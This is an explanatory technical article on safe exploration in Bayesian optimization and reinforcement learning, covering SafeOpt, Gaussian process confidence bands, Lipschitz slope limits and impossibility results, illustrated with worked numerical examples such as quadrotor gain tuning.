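# Safe exploration guarantees: the regularity assumptions behind them and why they weaken in large problems

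## What safe exploration is and the models it uses

Safe exploration means learning about an unknown system by running trials on it, without any trial being unsafe. The problem arises when the trials run on the real system and a bad one does damage. Tuning a robot's controller is a standard example. The controller turns measured errors (the robot is 20 cm too far left) into commands (tilt right), and a few numbers called gains set how strongly it reacts. Engineers often tune the gains on the robot itself because an accurate model of it is hard to get. Many candidate gains turn out badly. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) lists instability, violent overshoot and motors stuck at their limits as failures.

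Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, automated the tuning of a controller for a small commercial quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The controller had two gains, one for position error and one for velocity error. The algorithm could set each gain anywhere between −0.6 and 0.1, a range that deliberately included positive values certain to crash the drone. It started from the pair (−0.4, −0.4), which flew poorly but stably. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and the algorithm received a score for five seconds of flight. A pair counted as unsafe if it scored significantly worse than the starting pair. After 30 flights the algorithm had found a smooth, fast controller without flying an unsafe pair.

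Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, gave the problem its usual mathematical form. There is a set D of options (for the drone, pairs of gains) and a fixed function f that assigns a value to each option. Nobody knows f in advance. In round t the learner picks an option xₜ and receives a noisy measurement yₜ = f(xₜ) + εₜ. It looks for an option with a high value, subject to the condition

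f(xₜ) ≥ h for every t = 1, 2, 3, …

where h is the safety threshold. A trial with f(xₜ) < h is a safety violation. The condition concerns the true value and not the measurement, so a learner can commit a violation that a lucky measurement hides. It also rules out the usual bargain of learning by trial, in which one accepts a poor result now for the sake of what it reveals.

Here one function, f, measures both performance and safety, so the guarantee covers only the dangers that f measures. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated the two and allowed several safety functions, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. They did this because tracking accuracy alone had proved an inadequate measure of safety for a second controller. Very aggressive settings tracked well but amplified sensor noise, and the run ended in a serious crash. Once they added a limit of 0.5 radians per second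 on the drone's rotation, the algorithm avoided the dangerous settings.

### Origins and uses

By around 2010, there were proofs that some learning algorithms explore efficiently. Most of the proofs assumed ergodicity, meaning that from any state the agent can reach any other state by some way of acting, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems, such as a helicopter that can crash, would break long before such exploration finished. They therefore defined exploration as safe if, whenever the operator recalls the robot, some return policy can bring it back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general), so they imposed a stricter condition that is practical to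 compute, and tested the method on problems that included a map of Martian terrain.

Their setting was a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the state in which the next one is taken. Sui and colleagues instead studied a problem in which every trial starts afresh, as the drone's flights do. This allowed a simpler algorithm, SafeOpt, with stronger guarantees. They tested it on film ratings and on recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries, a data set of 351 electrical stimulations in 126 configurations. Bad configurations hinder rehabilitation and are often painful. A standard optimizer with no safety rule soon chose configurations below the threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the configurations it could reach.

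*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda for machine learning, called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the problems it covered. It noted that engineers can often hard-code a response to danger, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says control engineers can validate that an aircraft has an extremely low chance of failure, but modern machine learning has no comparable guarantee.

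The method has since spread through robotics. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies that tuned real hardware by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. They credit early results from the quadrotor project with bringing the safe variant into the field, and list later uses on industrial drives, pendulums and legged robots. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point to automated deep brain stimulation as a medical application.

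### Three demands that share the name of safety

The literature uses the word "safe" for at least three different demands, and meeting one of them does not mean meeting the others.

The hard safety requirement is that no trial be unsafe, from the first one on, at least with high probability:

P( f(xₜ) ≥ h for all t ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small failure probability that the user picks. The words "for all t" belong inside the probability. If each flight separately had a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, independently of the rest, a run of 30 flights would contain at least one unsafe flight with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent.

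Much work in reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) instead limits expected accumulated cost. Every step incurs a cost, and the average total over many episodes must stay below a budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show that single episodes can still exceed the budget. An agent gains one unit of reward and suffers one unit of damage each time it goes left, until it goes right. If the expected damage may not exceed 5, an optimal policy is to go left with probability 5/6 at every step. The damage then averages 5, but it follows a geometric distribution, so one episode in six has no damage and about 13 per cent have more than 10. If the damage must stay within 5 with probability 1, the optimal policy is to go left exactly five times and then right. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024)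 treats this stricter limit as a separate problem.

An expected-cost limit implies the hard requirement if it is tight enough. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, later steps are not discounted, and the expected total is at most δ, then the probability of any unsafe step is also at most δ, because it cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. The converse does not hold. A policy that has probability δ of an episode with 100 unsafe steps, and otherwise takes none, satisfies the hard requirement but has an expected cost of 100δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that a suitable expected-cost limit can imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

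The weakest safety requirement applies only to the final result of learning. For example, an engineer may require that the finished controller never overshoot by more than some amount, but allow any behavior during tuning. Stenger and colleagues call this constrained optimization and reserve "safe" for methods in which every sample must satisfy the constraints. They place methods with a failure budget, which permit a limited number of violations, between the two.

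The hard safety requirement is needed when a robot can break or a patient can be injured. A drone that breaks cannot fly again, so later flights cannot offset the failure in a long-run average. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* reports that in brain stimulation, slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that the safe limits differ from patient to patient. A good final setting does not undo a seizure during the search. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that studies aimed at extremely safety-critical uses, such as healthcare and planetary exploration, typically impose the constraint at every time step. Budgets on expected cost suit small harms that add up, such as wear or energy use. Constraints on the final answer suit simulators, and perhaps test rigs that can stop a bad trial before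 it does damage.

### Gaussian process regression

To meet the hard requirement, a learner has to judge each option before trying it, using the results of trials of other options. The usual tool is Gaussian process regression, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty estimate for every input.

It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over functions that stands for what one believes before any trial. A Gaussian process prior treats the unknown values of f as random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two things specify it: a mean, which most authors set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the values at x and x′. The kernel carries the assumption that similar inputs have similar values. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a kernel of the Matérn family,

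k(x, x′) = κ² (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r), with r = distance(x, x′) / ℓ

κ is the prior standard deviation, the typical size of the function's values, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how fast the correlation fades with distance. The correlation is 0.48 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two, and below 0.01 at four. The team set ℓ to 0.05 for both gains, while the permitted range was 0.7 wide, or 14 length scales. A single flight therefore gave information only about gains close to those it tested. The kernel also determines how smooth f can be. Predictions from this kernel can be differentiated once, whereas the squared exponential kernel, the other common choice, assumes infinitely differentiable functions.

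After n trials at x₁, …, xₙ with measurements y = (y₁, …, yₙ), the rules of conditional probability turn the prior into a posterior, which is again Gaussian at each input, with mean and variance

μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(x)

The vector kₙ(x) holds the covariances between x and the tried inputs, and the matrix K holds the covariances among the tried inputs. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction in uncertainty from the trials.

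Two invented flights show the formulas at work. Keep the second gain fixed and vary the first, with κ = 1, λ = 0.01, ℓ = 0.05 and a safety threshold of h = 0. Suppose that flights at −0.40 and −0.35 return 1.0 and 1.4. The two settings lie one length scale apart, so their covariance is 0.483. The setting halfway between them, −0.375, has covariance 0.785 with each. By symmetry both measurements get the same weight, 0.785 / (1.01 + 0.483) = 0.526. The predicted value is 0.526 × (1.0 + 1.4) = 1.26, the variance is 1 − 2 × 0.526 × 0.785 = 0.175, and the standard deviation is 0.42. The same formulas give predictions for settings beyond the second flight:

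| First gain | Predicted value | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.375 | 1.26 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| −0.325 | 1.04 | 0.61 | −0.18 |
| −0.25 | 0.18 | 0.99 | −1.80 |

A learner that tries only settings whose prediction clears the threshold by at least two standard deviations would accept −0.375 and reject the others. At −0.25, the model's prediction is almost the same as the prior it had before any flights.

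Doubling the length scale to 0.10, with the same two measurements, raises the prediction at −0.325 to 1.31, reduces the standard deviation to 0.35, and raises the lower figure from −0.18 to 0.61. The learner would now fly a setting it had refused, although nothing about the drone has changed. Choosing the length scale is therefore a safety decision. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed theirs before the first flight because length scales fitted during the search, to the few points the search has picked, are known to be unreliable. This requires someone to know a suitable value beforehand, and Stenger and colleagues remark that it is not always clear how to do so for a truly unknown function.

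### Why a predicted standard deviation is not yet a guarantee

The measurements y appear in the formula for the mean but not the variance, so with the kernel fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the trials took place and what the user assumed. If the flight at −0.35 had returned −3 instead of 1.4, every standard deviation in the table would be the same, even though −3 is far from the neighbouring result.

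Fiedler and colleagues identify two further gaps between this number and a safety guarantee. The standard deviation describes one input at a time, but a safe learner relies on its limits holding at all inputs and in all rounds together. Even if the model is exactly right, each true value has a 2.3 per cent chance of lying more than two standard deviations below its prediction. On a grid of 50 by 50 settings, the size Sui and colleagues used in their synthetic tests, that makes an average of about 57 of the 2,500 settings, usually in clumps because neighbouring values are correlated.

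The other gap concerns what the probability refers to. The Gaussian process model treats f as random, so "97.7 per cent" is an average over all the functions that the posterior allows. The drone has one fixed performance function, which was not drawn from a prior. Suppose this function dips below the threshold between two tested settings, and the dip is narrower than the length scale allows for. If the experiment were repeated with fresh measurement noise, the learner would enter the same dip nearly every time, so the failure rate relevant to the drone's owner would be close to 100 per cent, whatever the model's average.

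What a safety proof needs is a confidence band, a lower and an upper limit around the prediction, that contains the one true function everywhere and at all times:

P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ β σₜ(x) for all x and all t ) ≥ 1 − δ

In this statement, f is fixed and only the data are random. The band extends β standard deviations on each side, where β is called the scaling factor. Some theorems supply a valid β, but they require a known limit on how large and rough f is relative to the kernel (its RKHS norm), which is hard to derive from ordinary engineering knowledge. Stenger and colleagues report that applications usually set β to a constant such as 2 or 3 instead. Fiedler and colleagues found that all the earlier implementations they knew of SafeOpt and its variants used a heuristic of this kind, which gives up the theoretical guarantee. The quadrotor flew with β = 2, and its designers say that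 a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole run.

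## How a safety proof works and why it needs assumptions

Under the hard safety requirement, a learner must use trials of other options to judge whether an untried one is safe. Those trials help only if the untried option's value is related to the values already observed. Suppose that many flights at a gain setting of 0.30 have shown that the drone's score there is 0.5, well above a threshold of 0. If f can be any function, the score at 0.31 could still be 10 or −10, and another thousand flights at 0.30 would not rule out either value. Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless without assumptions about f, because the learner would not even know where to begin.

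### What a safe learner cannot do

A learner can always stay safe by repeating actions known to be safe, but it then misses any better ones. Researchers measure this shortfall as regret, which is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss from playing the best safe action every round. If learning succeeds, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

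The smallest example has two actions. Action A is safe and has a loss of 0.5 per round. Action B has no loss, but the learner does not know whether it is safe. Trials of A give no information about B, so until the learner first tries B, its records are the same whether B is safe or unsafe. The probability p that it ever tries B is therefore also the same in both cases. A hard safety requirement with δ = 0.01 limits p to 1 per cent over the whole run. Even when B is safe, the learner therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of never trying it, which results in a regret of 500 after 1,000 rounds.

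Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, proved the general version. Let P be a set of safe actions that meets two premises:

- Nobody can expand P. For every action outside P, the class of possible safety functions contains one that agrees with the true function on all of P and makes the outside action unsafe.
- P is poor. Every action in it costs at least c* more per round than the best safe action.

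Then every algorithm that guarantees safety in each round with high probability has

Regret after T rounds ≥ T · c*

The proof gives the learner all of P at the start, which can only help it. While it plays within P, it can learn at most the exact safety value of each action in P. By the first premise, every action outside P could still be unsafe given that knowledge, so the learner never leaves P. By the second premise, it then loses at least c* in every round. (As in the two-action example, the learner may risk an action outside P with the small probability that the requirement allows, and the bound excludes those runs.) The argument covers only learners that must act in every round, because one that may abstain and pass the decision to a supervisor isn't limited to the actions in P.

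The obstacle can arise even when the unknown function would be easy to learn if the learner could try any action. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the safety value of an action a is the product f·a, where f is an unknown vector of length at most 1, and the only action known to be safe is a = 0. Linear regression would soon find f from trials in different directions. But a trial at 0 returns f·0 = 0 plus noise, whatever f is, so the learner learns nothing about f and stays at 0. If the learner knows that all actions up to some length b are safe, it can make small trials in every direction. For that case, Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √T / b.

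Similar results hold in neighbouring fields. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) cites a proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can stay safe in every round and also keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T. This is true even in simple bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with random payoffs. To avoid this, the paper assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints by a margin and that the learner knows such a policy in advance.

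The difficulty comes from requiring every trial to be safe. Sridharan and Yoo show that much of it disappears if the learner only has to keep the sum of constraint values small in the long run, because it can then try any action that might be safe and correct itself afterwards. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) also adopts a weaker goal, which is for the share of episodes that are not approximately safe to shrink to zero. Its reason is that a learner with no prior knowledge cannot know that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once.

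Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, make the same point about one of the simplest moving systems. Its next position is a·x + b·u plus random noise, where x is the present position and u is the command. The controller must keep the expected next position within fixed limits without knowing a or b. Schiffer and Janson remark that no first action is safe for all possible values of a and b.

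For example, suppose the limits are −1 and 1 and the present position is 0.5. Whatever command u the controller picks, a system with b = 1 and a = 4 − 2u moves to 0.5a + u = 2, which is out of bounds, although the command u − 2 would have brought it to 0. The only position with a command that is safe for every a and b is 0, where the command 0 keeps the system in place. But that command reveals nothing about a or b, and the first random disturbance moves the system away from 0.

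Schiffer and Janson therefore assume that a and b lie in known intervals, and that the designer already has a controller that keeps the system within its limits. If a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and b between 0.9 and 1.1, then from position 0.5 the command −0.5 leads to an expected position between −0.15 and 0.15. This command is safe for every system the intervals allow. The assumptions behind other safe learners also rule out candidates for the unknown system until some untried option is safe under all that remain.

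### SafeOpt, step by step

SafeOpt mainly relies on a limit to how fast f can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between two options and L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in f per unit of distance. The user supplies L, a kernel, a threshold h, a finite set D of options and a safe seed set S₀. Each round then follows these steps.

The algorithm uses the trials so far to compute a confidence band μ(x) ± β σ(x) for every option x, then intersects it with the bands from all earlier rounds. The resulting lower limit lₜ(x) can only rise over time, and the upper limit uₜ(x) can only fall. On the seed set, the lower limit starts at h. Intersecting the bands keeps the safe set from shrinking, but it also makes errors permanent, because a lower limit that is too high in one round stays too high in all later rounds.

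**Safe set.** An option x′ joins the safe set Sₜ if some option x in the previous safe set satisfies

lₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The left side is the lowest value f could have at x′, given the lower limit at x and the steepest permitted fall from there. Take h = 0 and L = 2, and suppose the lower limit at x = 0.3 is 0.4 after a first flight there. At a slope of 2, f would need a distance of 0.2 to fall from 0.4 to 0, so the flight certifies every setting from 0.1 to 0.5. In general, an option x certifies every option within a distance of (lₜ(x) − h) / L.

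A learner that knows only that lower limit and L cannot guarantee safety outside the interval, because the true function could be 0.4 − 2·|x − 0.3|. This function obeys the slope limit, matches the lower limit at 0.3, and is negative everywhere outside the interval. This is the same impossibility argument as before, except that the boundary moves outwards as the learner collects data.

With several safety functions, as in the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, a new option must pass this test for each function. A different option x may certify it for each one.

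**Potential maximisers** are the safe options that could still turn out to be the best. An option qualifies if its upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit in the safe set.

**Potential expanders** are the safe options that could still enlarge the safe set. A safe option x qualifies if uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set. This is the safe-set test with the upper limit in place of the lower, and it checks whether a very good result at x would certify any new option as safe.

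The algorithm next tries the potential maximiser or expander with the widest band, because that option is the most uncertain.

To continue the example, let the permitted settings be 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The band after the first flight might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Setting | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
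| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The settings 0.1 and 0.5 are in the safe set only because of the slope limit, since the lower limits of their bands are negative. All five settings are potential maximisers, because every upper limit exceeds 0.4. All five are also potential expanders, because even at 0.3 an actual score of 0.8 would certify settings up to 0.4 away, including 0.0 and 0.6. The bands are widest at 0.1 and 0.5, so the next flight tests one of those. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the same behaviour for many common kernels: at first the algorithm explores almost exclusively, at the edge of the known safe set.

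Suppose the algorithm flies 0.5 and the band there narrows to between 0.1 and 0.5. Adding 0.6 requires a lower limit of 0.2, so the safe set stays the same while the algorithm tries other settings and returns to 0.5. Suppose further flights narrow the band at 0.5 to between 0.22 and 0.38. Now 0.22 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so 0.6 joins the safe set. The setting 0.5 then drops off both lists, and the algorithm has no reason to fly it again. Its upper limit of 0.38 is below the 0.4 already guaranteed at 0.3, and even a value of 0.38 would be too low to certify 0.7, because 0.38 − 2 × 0.2 is negative.

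SafeOpt uses its list of expanders to make progress. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that also stays inside the safe set but always picks the option with the highest upper limit. On random functions, the simpler rule did worse on average. It neglected poor options close to the threshold, which were sometimes the only way to reach better ones, and got stuck at a local optimum. Both rules were very unlikely to try an unsafe option because they certified options in the same way.

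### The proof of safety and its premises

The proof that SafeOpt never leaves the safe region takes a few lines. Berkenkamp and colleagues write it as an induction over rounds. At the start, every option in the seed set is safe by assumption. Now take any option x′ in the safe set of a later round t. By the update rule, some x in the previous safe set satisfies the first of these inequalities, and the other two follow:

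h ≤ lₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) (the update rule)

lₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) (the true value lies above the lower limit)

f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′) (f cannot fall faster than L)

Together they give f(x′) ≥ h. The algorithm picks every trial from the safe set, so every trial is safe. In the example, f(0.5) cannot be below 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.

Errors do not build up as the first option certifies the second, the second certifies the third, and so on. This is because each step relies on a true lower limit at x and a true slope limit, and the confidence band covers all options and rounds at once. The safety guarantee is therefore as strong for the hundredth certified option as for the first, and a single failure probability δ covers the whole run.

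The full list of premises is:

1. **Valid confidence band.** The true f lies between the lower and upper limits at every option and in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. A theorem supplies such a band if f belongs to the kernel's function class and the user knows a bound on its norm.
2. **Valid slope limit.** Between any two options, f changes by no more than L times their distance.
3. **Safe seed.** The learner starts with at least one option, and every option in its seed set is safe.
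4. **Noise as assumed.** The measurement errors average zero whatever happened before, and large errors are rare to a known degree. Sui and colleagues assume errors within a fixed bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume sub-Gaussian errors, whose extremes are no more likely than those of a Gaussian with a known spread.
5. **Unchanging system.** Every trial measures the same f, so an old result still describes the system at the next trial.

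The theorem behind the confidence band needs the premises on noise and on an unchanging system, although neither appears in the three inequalities. For example, if the drone's battery weakens during the session, the lower limit at 0.3 describes how the drone behaved earlier and may no longer hold.

Designers can rely less on some of these premises by relying more on others. Sui and colleagues mention a variant that certifies an option when its own lower limit clears the threshold, without using the slope limit L. Safety then depends entirely on the band. In the table above, this variant would certify 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 but not 0.1 or 0.5.

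*A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (Lau, Srivastava and Bopardikar, 2023) replaces the fixed L with upper limits on the slope, which its algorithm, SafeSlope, computes from the Gaussian process. The designer no longer has to specify L, but must assume that f is a random draw from that Gaussian process and accept a second failure probability for the slopes.

### Safety and exploration are separate theorems

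A learner that only ever flies the starting pair of gains satisfies the safety theorem but never improves. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) therefore defines safety and finding the best option as separate requirements. In its main example, a scientist compares several drugs without giving any patient an unsafe dose. An algorithm is δ-safe if it meets the hard safety requirement, and δ-PAC (probably approximately correct) if it names the best drug with probability at least 1 − δ.

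They also prove that requiring safety increases the number of patients needed. When benefit and side effects both rise in proportion to the dose, the learner has to find each drug's safety limit as well as which drug works better.

In SafeOpt's exploration theorem, the learner's target is the best option in the reachable safe set. This set contains everything the learner could certify as safe, starting from the seed set, if it could measure f up to an error of ε. The learner would first certify every x′ for which some seed x satisfies f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, then repeat the step from the newly certified options until it found no more. The best option in this set may be much worse than the best safe option overall.

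Unsafe settings can keep SafeOpt from reaching a better region beyond them, and so can safe settings with low scores. On the example grid, with L = 2 and steps of 0.1, SafeOpt can use a setting to certify its neighbour only if that setting scores at least 0.2 + ε. It will therefore never cross a long stretch of settings that score 0.15, even though all of them are safe.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the option with the highest lower limit is within ε of the target after t* trials, where t* is the smallest number with

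t* / (β² γ) ≥ C · (N + 1) / ε²

N is the number of options that exact measurements would make reachable. The maximum information gain γ is the most information that t* measurements can provide about f. The constant C equals 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ), where λ is the noise variance.

The proof works in stages. While the safe set does not grow, the lists of maximisers and expanders can only shrink, and each trial measures the option on them with the widest band. Since the measurements can provide only limited information in total, that width must eventually fall below ε. Suppose some reachable option x′ is still missing from the safe set at that point. Then some safe x has f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. The upper limit at x is at least f(x), so x is on the list of expanders and its band is narrower than ε. The lower limit at x is therefore at least f(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x′, so x′ cannot be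 missing. Each stage ends either with a larger safe set or with no reachable option missing. The safe set can grow at most N times, which is why N appears in the bound.

The bound is finite but very loose. For a kernel with κ = 1, λ = 0.01, β = 2, 50 reachable settings and ε = 0.1, t* would exceed 80,000 trials even if γ never grew beyond its value after a single measurement. The quadrotor, by comparison, needed 30 flights. So the theorem shows that exploration ends, but the bound is a poor estimate of how long it takes.

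In practice, one would rather use the width of the bands to decide when to stop than wait until step t*. Sui and colleagues propose stopping SafeOpt once every band on the two lists is narrower than ε. This guarantees finding the best reachable option to within ε, but not the best safe option overall, which the impossibility argument shows cannot be guaranteed. Wang and colleagues object that SafeOpt and its successor have no stopping rule that guarantees the optimum, which is too strong a claim about SafeOpt.

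The two proofs use different conditions:

| Condition | Safety | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| f never lies below its lower limit | needed | needed |
| f never lies above its upper limit | not needed | needed |
| f obeys the slope limit L | needed | not needed |
| Safe seed, noise as assumed, unchanging system | needed | needed |
| Finite set of options, trials at the widest band, slowly growing information gain | not needed | needed |

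The exploration proof uses the slope limit L to define the reachable set, but it never uses the assumption that f obeys L. If L is too small, SafeOpt is still guaranteed to finish exploring the reachable set, but that set may contain unsafe options. In the SafeSlope theorem of Lau and colleagues, too, only the safety guarantee depends on the slopes being right. The theorem guarantees safety with probability 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, where δ₁ covers errors in the band for f and δ₂ covers errors in the slopes, and it guarantees the optimum with probability 1 − δ₁.

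### Bad luck and false premises

Since f is fixed, the probability 1 − δ refers only to randomness in the measurements. The guarantee can fail when measurement errors mostly point the same way. If several flights at 0.3 all happen to score too high, the lower limit there can end up above the true value, and the algorithm may certify unsafe settings. For every function that meets the premises, the theorem keeps the chance of any such failure over the entire run below δ. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses f, as long as its norm stays within the bound.

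δ gives no protection if a premise is false. Suppose the user enters L = 2, but to the right of 0.3 the drone's score falls at a rate of 5, from 0.5 at 0.3 to 0 at 0.4 and −0.5 at 0.5. The first flight gives a correct lower limit of 0.4 at 0.3. Using L = 2, the algorithm certifies 0.5 as safe and flies there because the band is among its widest, but the setting is unsafe. Since the failure did not come from an unlucky measurement, repeating the experiment would most likely give the same result.

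A stricter δ would only postpone this. It widens the band, so the lower limit on the score at setting 0.3 might start at 0.3 instead of 0.4, and setting 0.5 would at first stay outside the safe set. But setting 0.3 is still an expander, so the algorithm keeps testing it, and each further flight tends to raise the lower limit towards the true score of 0.5. Once the limit reaches 0.4, the algorithm certifies the unsafe setting. More data narrows the band at setting 0.3 but doesn't correct the wrong assumption about the slope.

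An experiment by Fiedler and colleagues shows how differently the two kinds of failure behave. They generated 100 random functions from the class that belongs to their kernel, and 10,000 noisy data sets for each function. The kernel and the noise were as assumed, and only the scaling factor was wrong, because they used the popular constant β = 2 instead of a value from a theorem. On average, the true function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is close to the largest possible for that average. The failure rate must therefore have been near zero for many functions and near 100 per cent for others, and an engineer, who has only one function, does not know which group it belongs to.

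The user's doubts about the premises therefore add to δ. A user who is 90 per cent sure that all five premises hold can limit the chance of an unsafe trial only to 0.1 + 0.9δ, which is 10.9 per cent for δ = 0.01 and still 10.1 per cent for δ = 0.001.

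## Assuming a limit on how fast safety can change

Doubts about the premises add to δ, so it matters how far a user can trust each premise. The slope limit is the easiest one to picture.

### Lipschitz continuity

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if a single finite L satisfies SafeOpt's slope limit, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′), for every pair of options. This is stronger than ordinary continuity, which only requires f(x′) to approach f(x) as x′ approaches x. The square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but no finite L works for it because its slope grows without bound near 0. It rises by 0.01 between 0 and 0.0001, a slope of 100, and by 0.001 between 0 and 0.000001, a slope of 1,000.

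A Lipschitz function does not have to be differentiable. For example, |x − 0.3| is Lipschitz with L = 1 but has no derivative at its kink, x = 0.3. The function x² sin(1/x²), set to 0 at x = 0, is differentiable everywhere but not Lipschitz, because it oscillates so fast near 0 that its derivative is unbounded. A differentiable function on an interval is Lipschitz with constant L if its derivative never exceeds L in absolute value.

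Hölder continuity is a weaker condition that still lets a learner extrapolate:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C · d(x, x′)^α, with 0 < α ≤ 1

With α = 1, the Hölder condition is the Lipschitz condition. The square root satisfies it with C = 1 and α = 1/2. If an option clears the safety threshold by a margin m, every option within a distance of (m/C)^(1/α) is guaranteed to be safe. With the square root's constants, that distance is 0.16 for a margin of 0.4, but only 0.0016 for a margin of 0.04. A learner that relies on a Hölder limit with α < 1 therefore slows down sharply near the threshold.

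The value of L also depends on the units of the inputs. If an engineer rescales the drone's range of gains, which is 0.7 wide, to run from 0 to 1, an L of 2 becomes 1.4.

### What a wrong constant does

In the earlier example, the algorithm used a lower limit of 0.4 at setting 0.3 and a constant of L = 2 to certify the interval from 0.1 to 0.5. If the true constant is 5, the same lower limit justifies a radius of only 0.4 / 5 = 0.08, or the interval from 0.22 to 0.38. The other 60 per cent of the certified interval may be unsafe. With two gains instead of one, the justified region is a disc with only 16 per cent of the certified area.

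Using L = 5 restores safety but can stop the learner from exploring any further. On a grid with steps of 0.1, a setting must exceed the threshold by 0.5 before the learner can certify the neighbouring setting, and a lower limit of 0.4 is not enough.

### A feedback gain at the stability limit

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, describe a very simple system with a steep safety function. Its distance from its resting point is multiplied by a at every step, where a depends on the controller. The system slowly settles if a = 0.9999 but moves away exponentially if a = 1.0001. From a starting distance of 1, the distance after 100,000 steps is 0.00005 in the first case and about 22,000 in the second.

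For a trial of fixed length the slope is finite, but it varies enormously. After 100 steps the distance is a¹⁰⁰:

| a | Distance after 100 steps | Slope (change in distance per unit of a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 100 |
| 1.10 | 13,781 | 1,250,000 |

Suppose a trial is safe if the final distance is at most 2, so that f = 2 − a¹⁰⁰ and h = 0. All settings up to about 1.007 are safe. But a constant must be 1.25 million to hold over the whole range from 0.9 to 1.1, because the slope is steepest at 1.1. A learner that starts at 0.9, with a margin of almost 2, can move only 0.0000016 per trial. It needs more than 60,000 trials to reach a = 1, even if every measurement is exact.

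Nearly all of the constant L comes from settings that a safe learner will never try. Tokmak and colleagues expect rough behaviour in the unsafe areas. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out more generally that a single pair of points can make L arbitrarily large, even if the function is almost constant everywhere else.

For a continuous function on a range without gaps, safety does not require the full constant. A straight line from a safe setting to an unsafe one must first cross the threshold, and only the slope on the safe side determines how close that crossing can be. In the example, that slope never exceeds 199, and a learner with L = 199 would certify settings beyond a = 1 after about a dozen exact trials. But to choose 199, the user would have to know how steep f is just inside a boundary that nobody has located.

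### Contact and software rules

When f jumps, even this weaker requirement fails. In an example with invented numbers, a walking robot has to clear a step 5 cm high, and the setting is how high it lifts its foot. The robot scores 0.5 if it lifts its foot above 5 cm. Otherwise its toe catches, it falls, and it scores −0.5. No finite L fits this function if the lift can vary continuously.

Every function on a finite grid has a finite L, but this does not help the learner. With settings 0.1 cm apart, the valid constant is 1 / 0.1 = 10 per cm. From a setting that scores 0.5, the learner can then certify only settings within 0.05 cm. No other setting is that close, so the learner never leaves its seed set.

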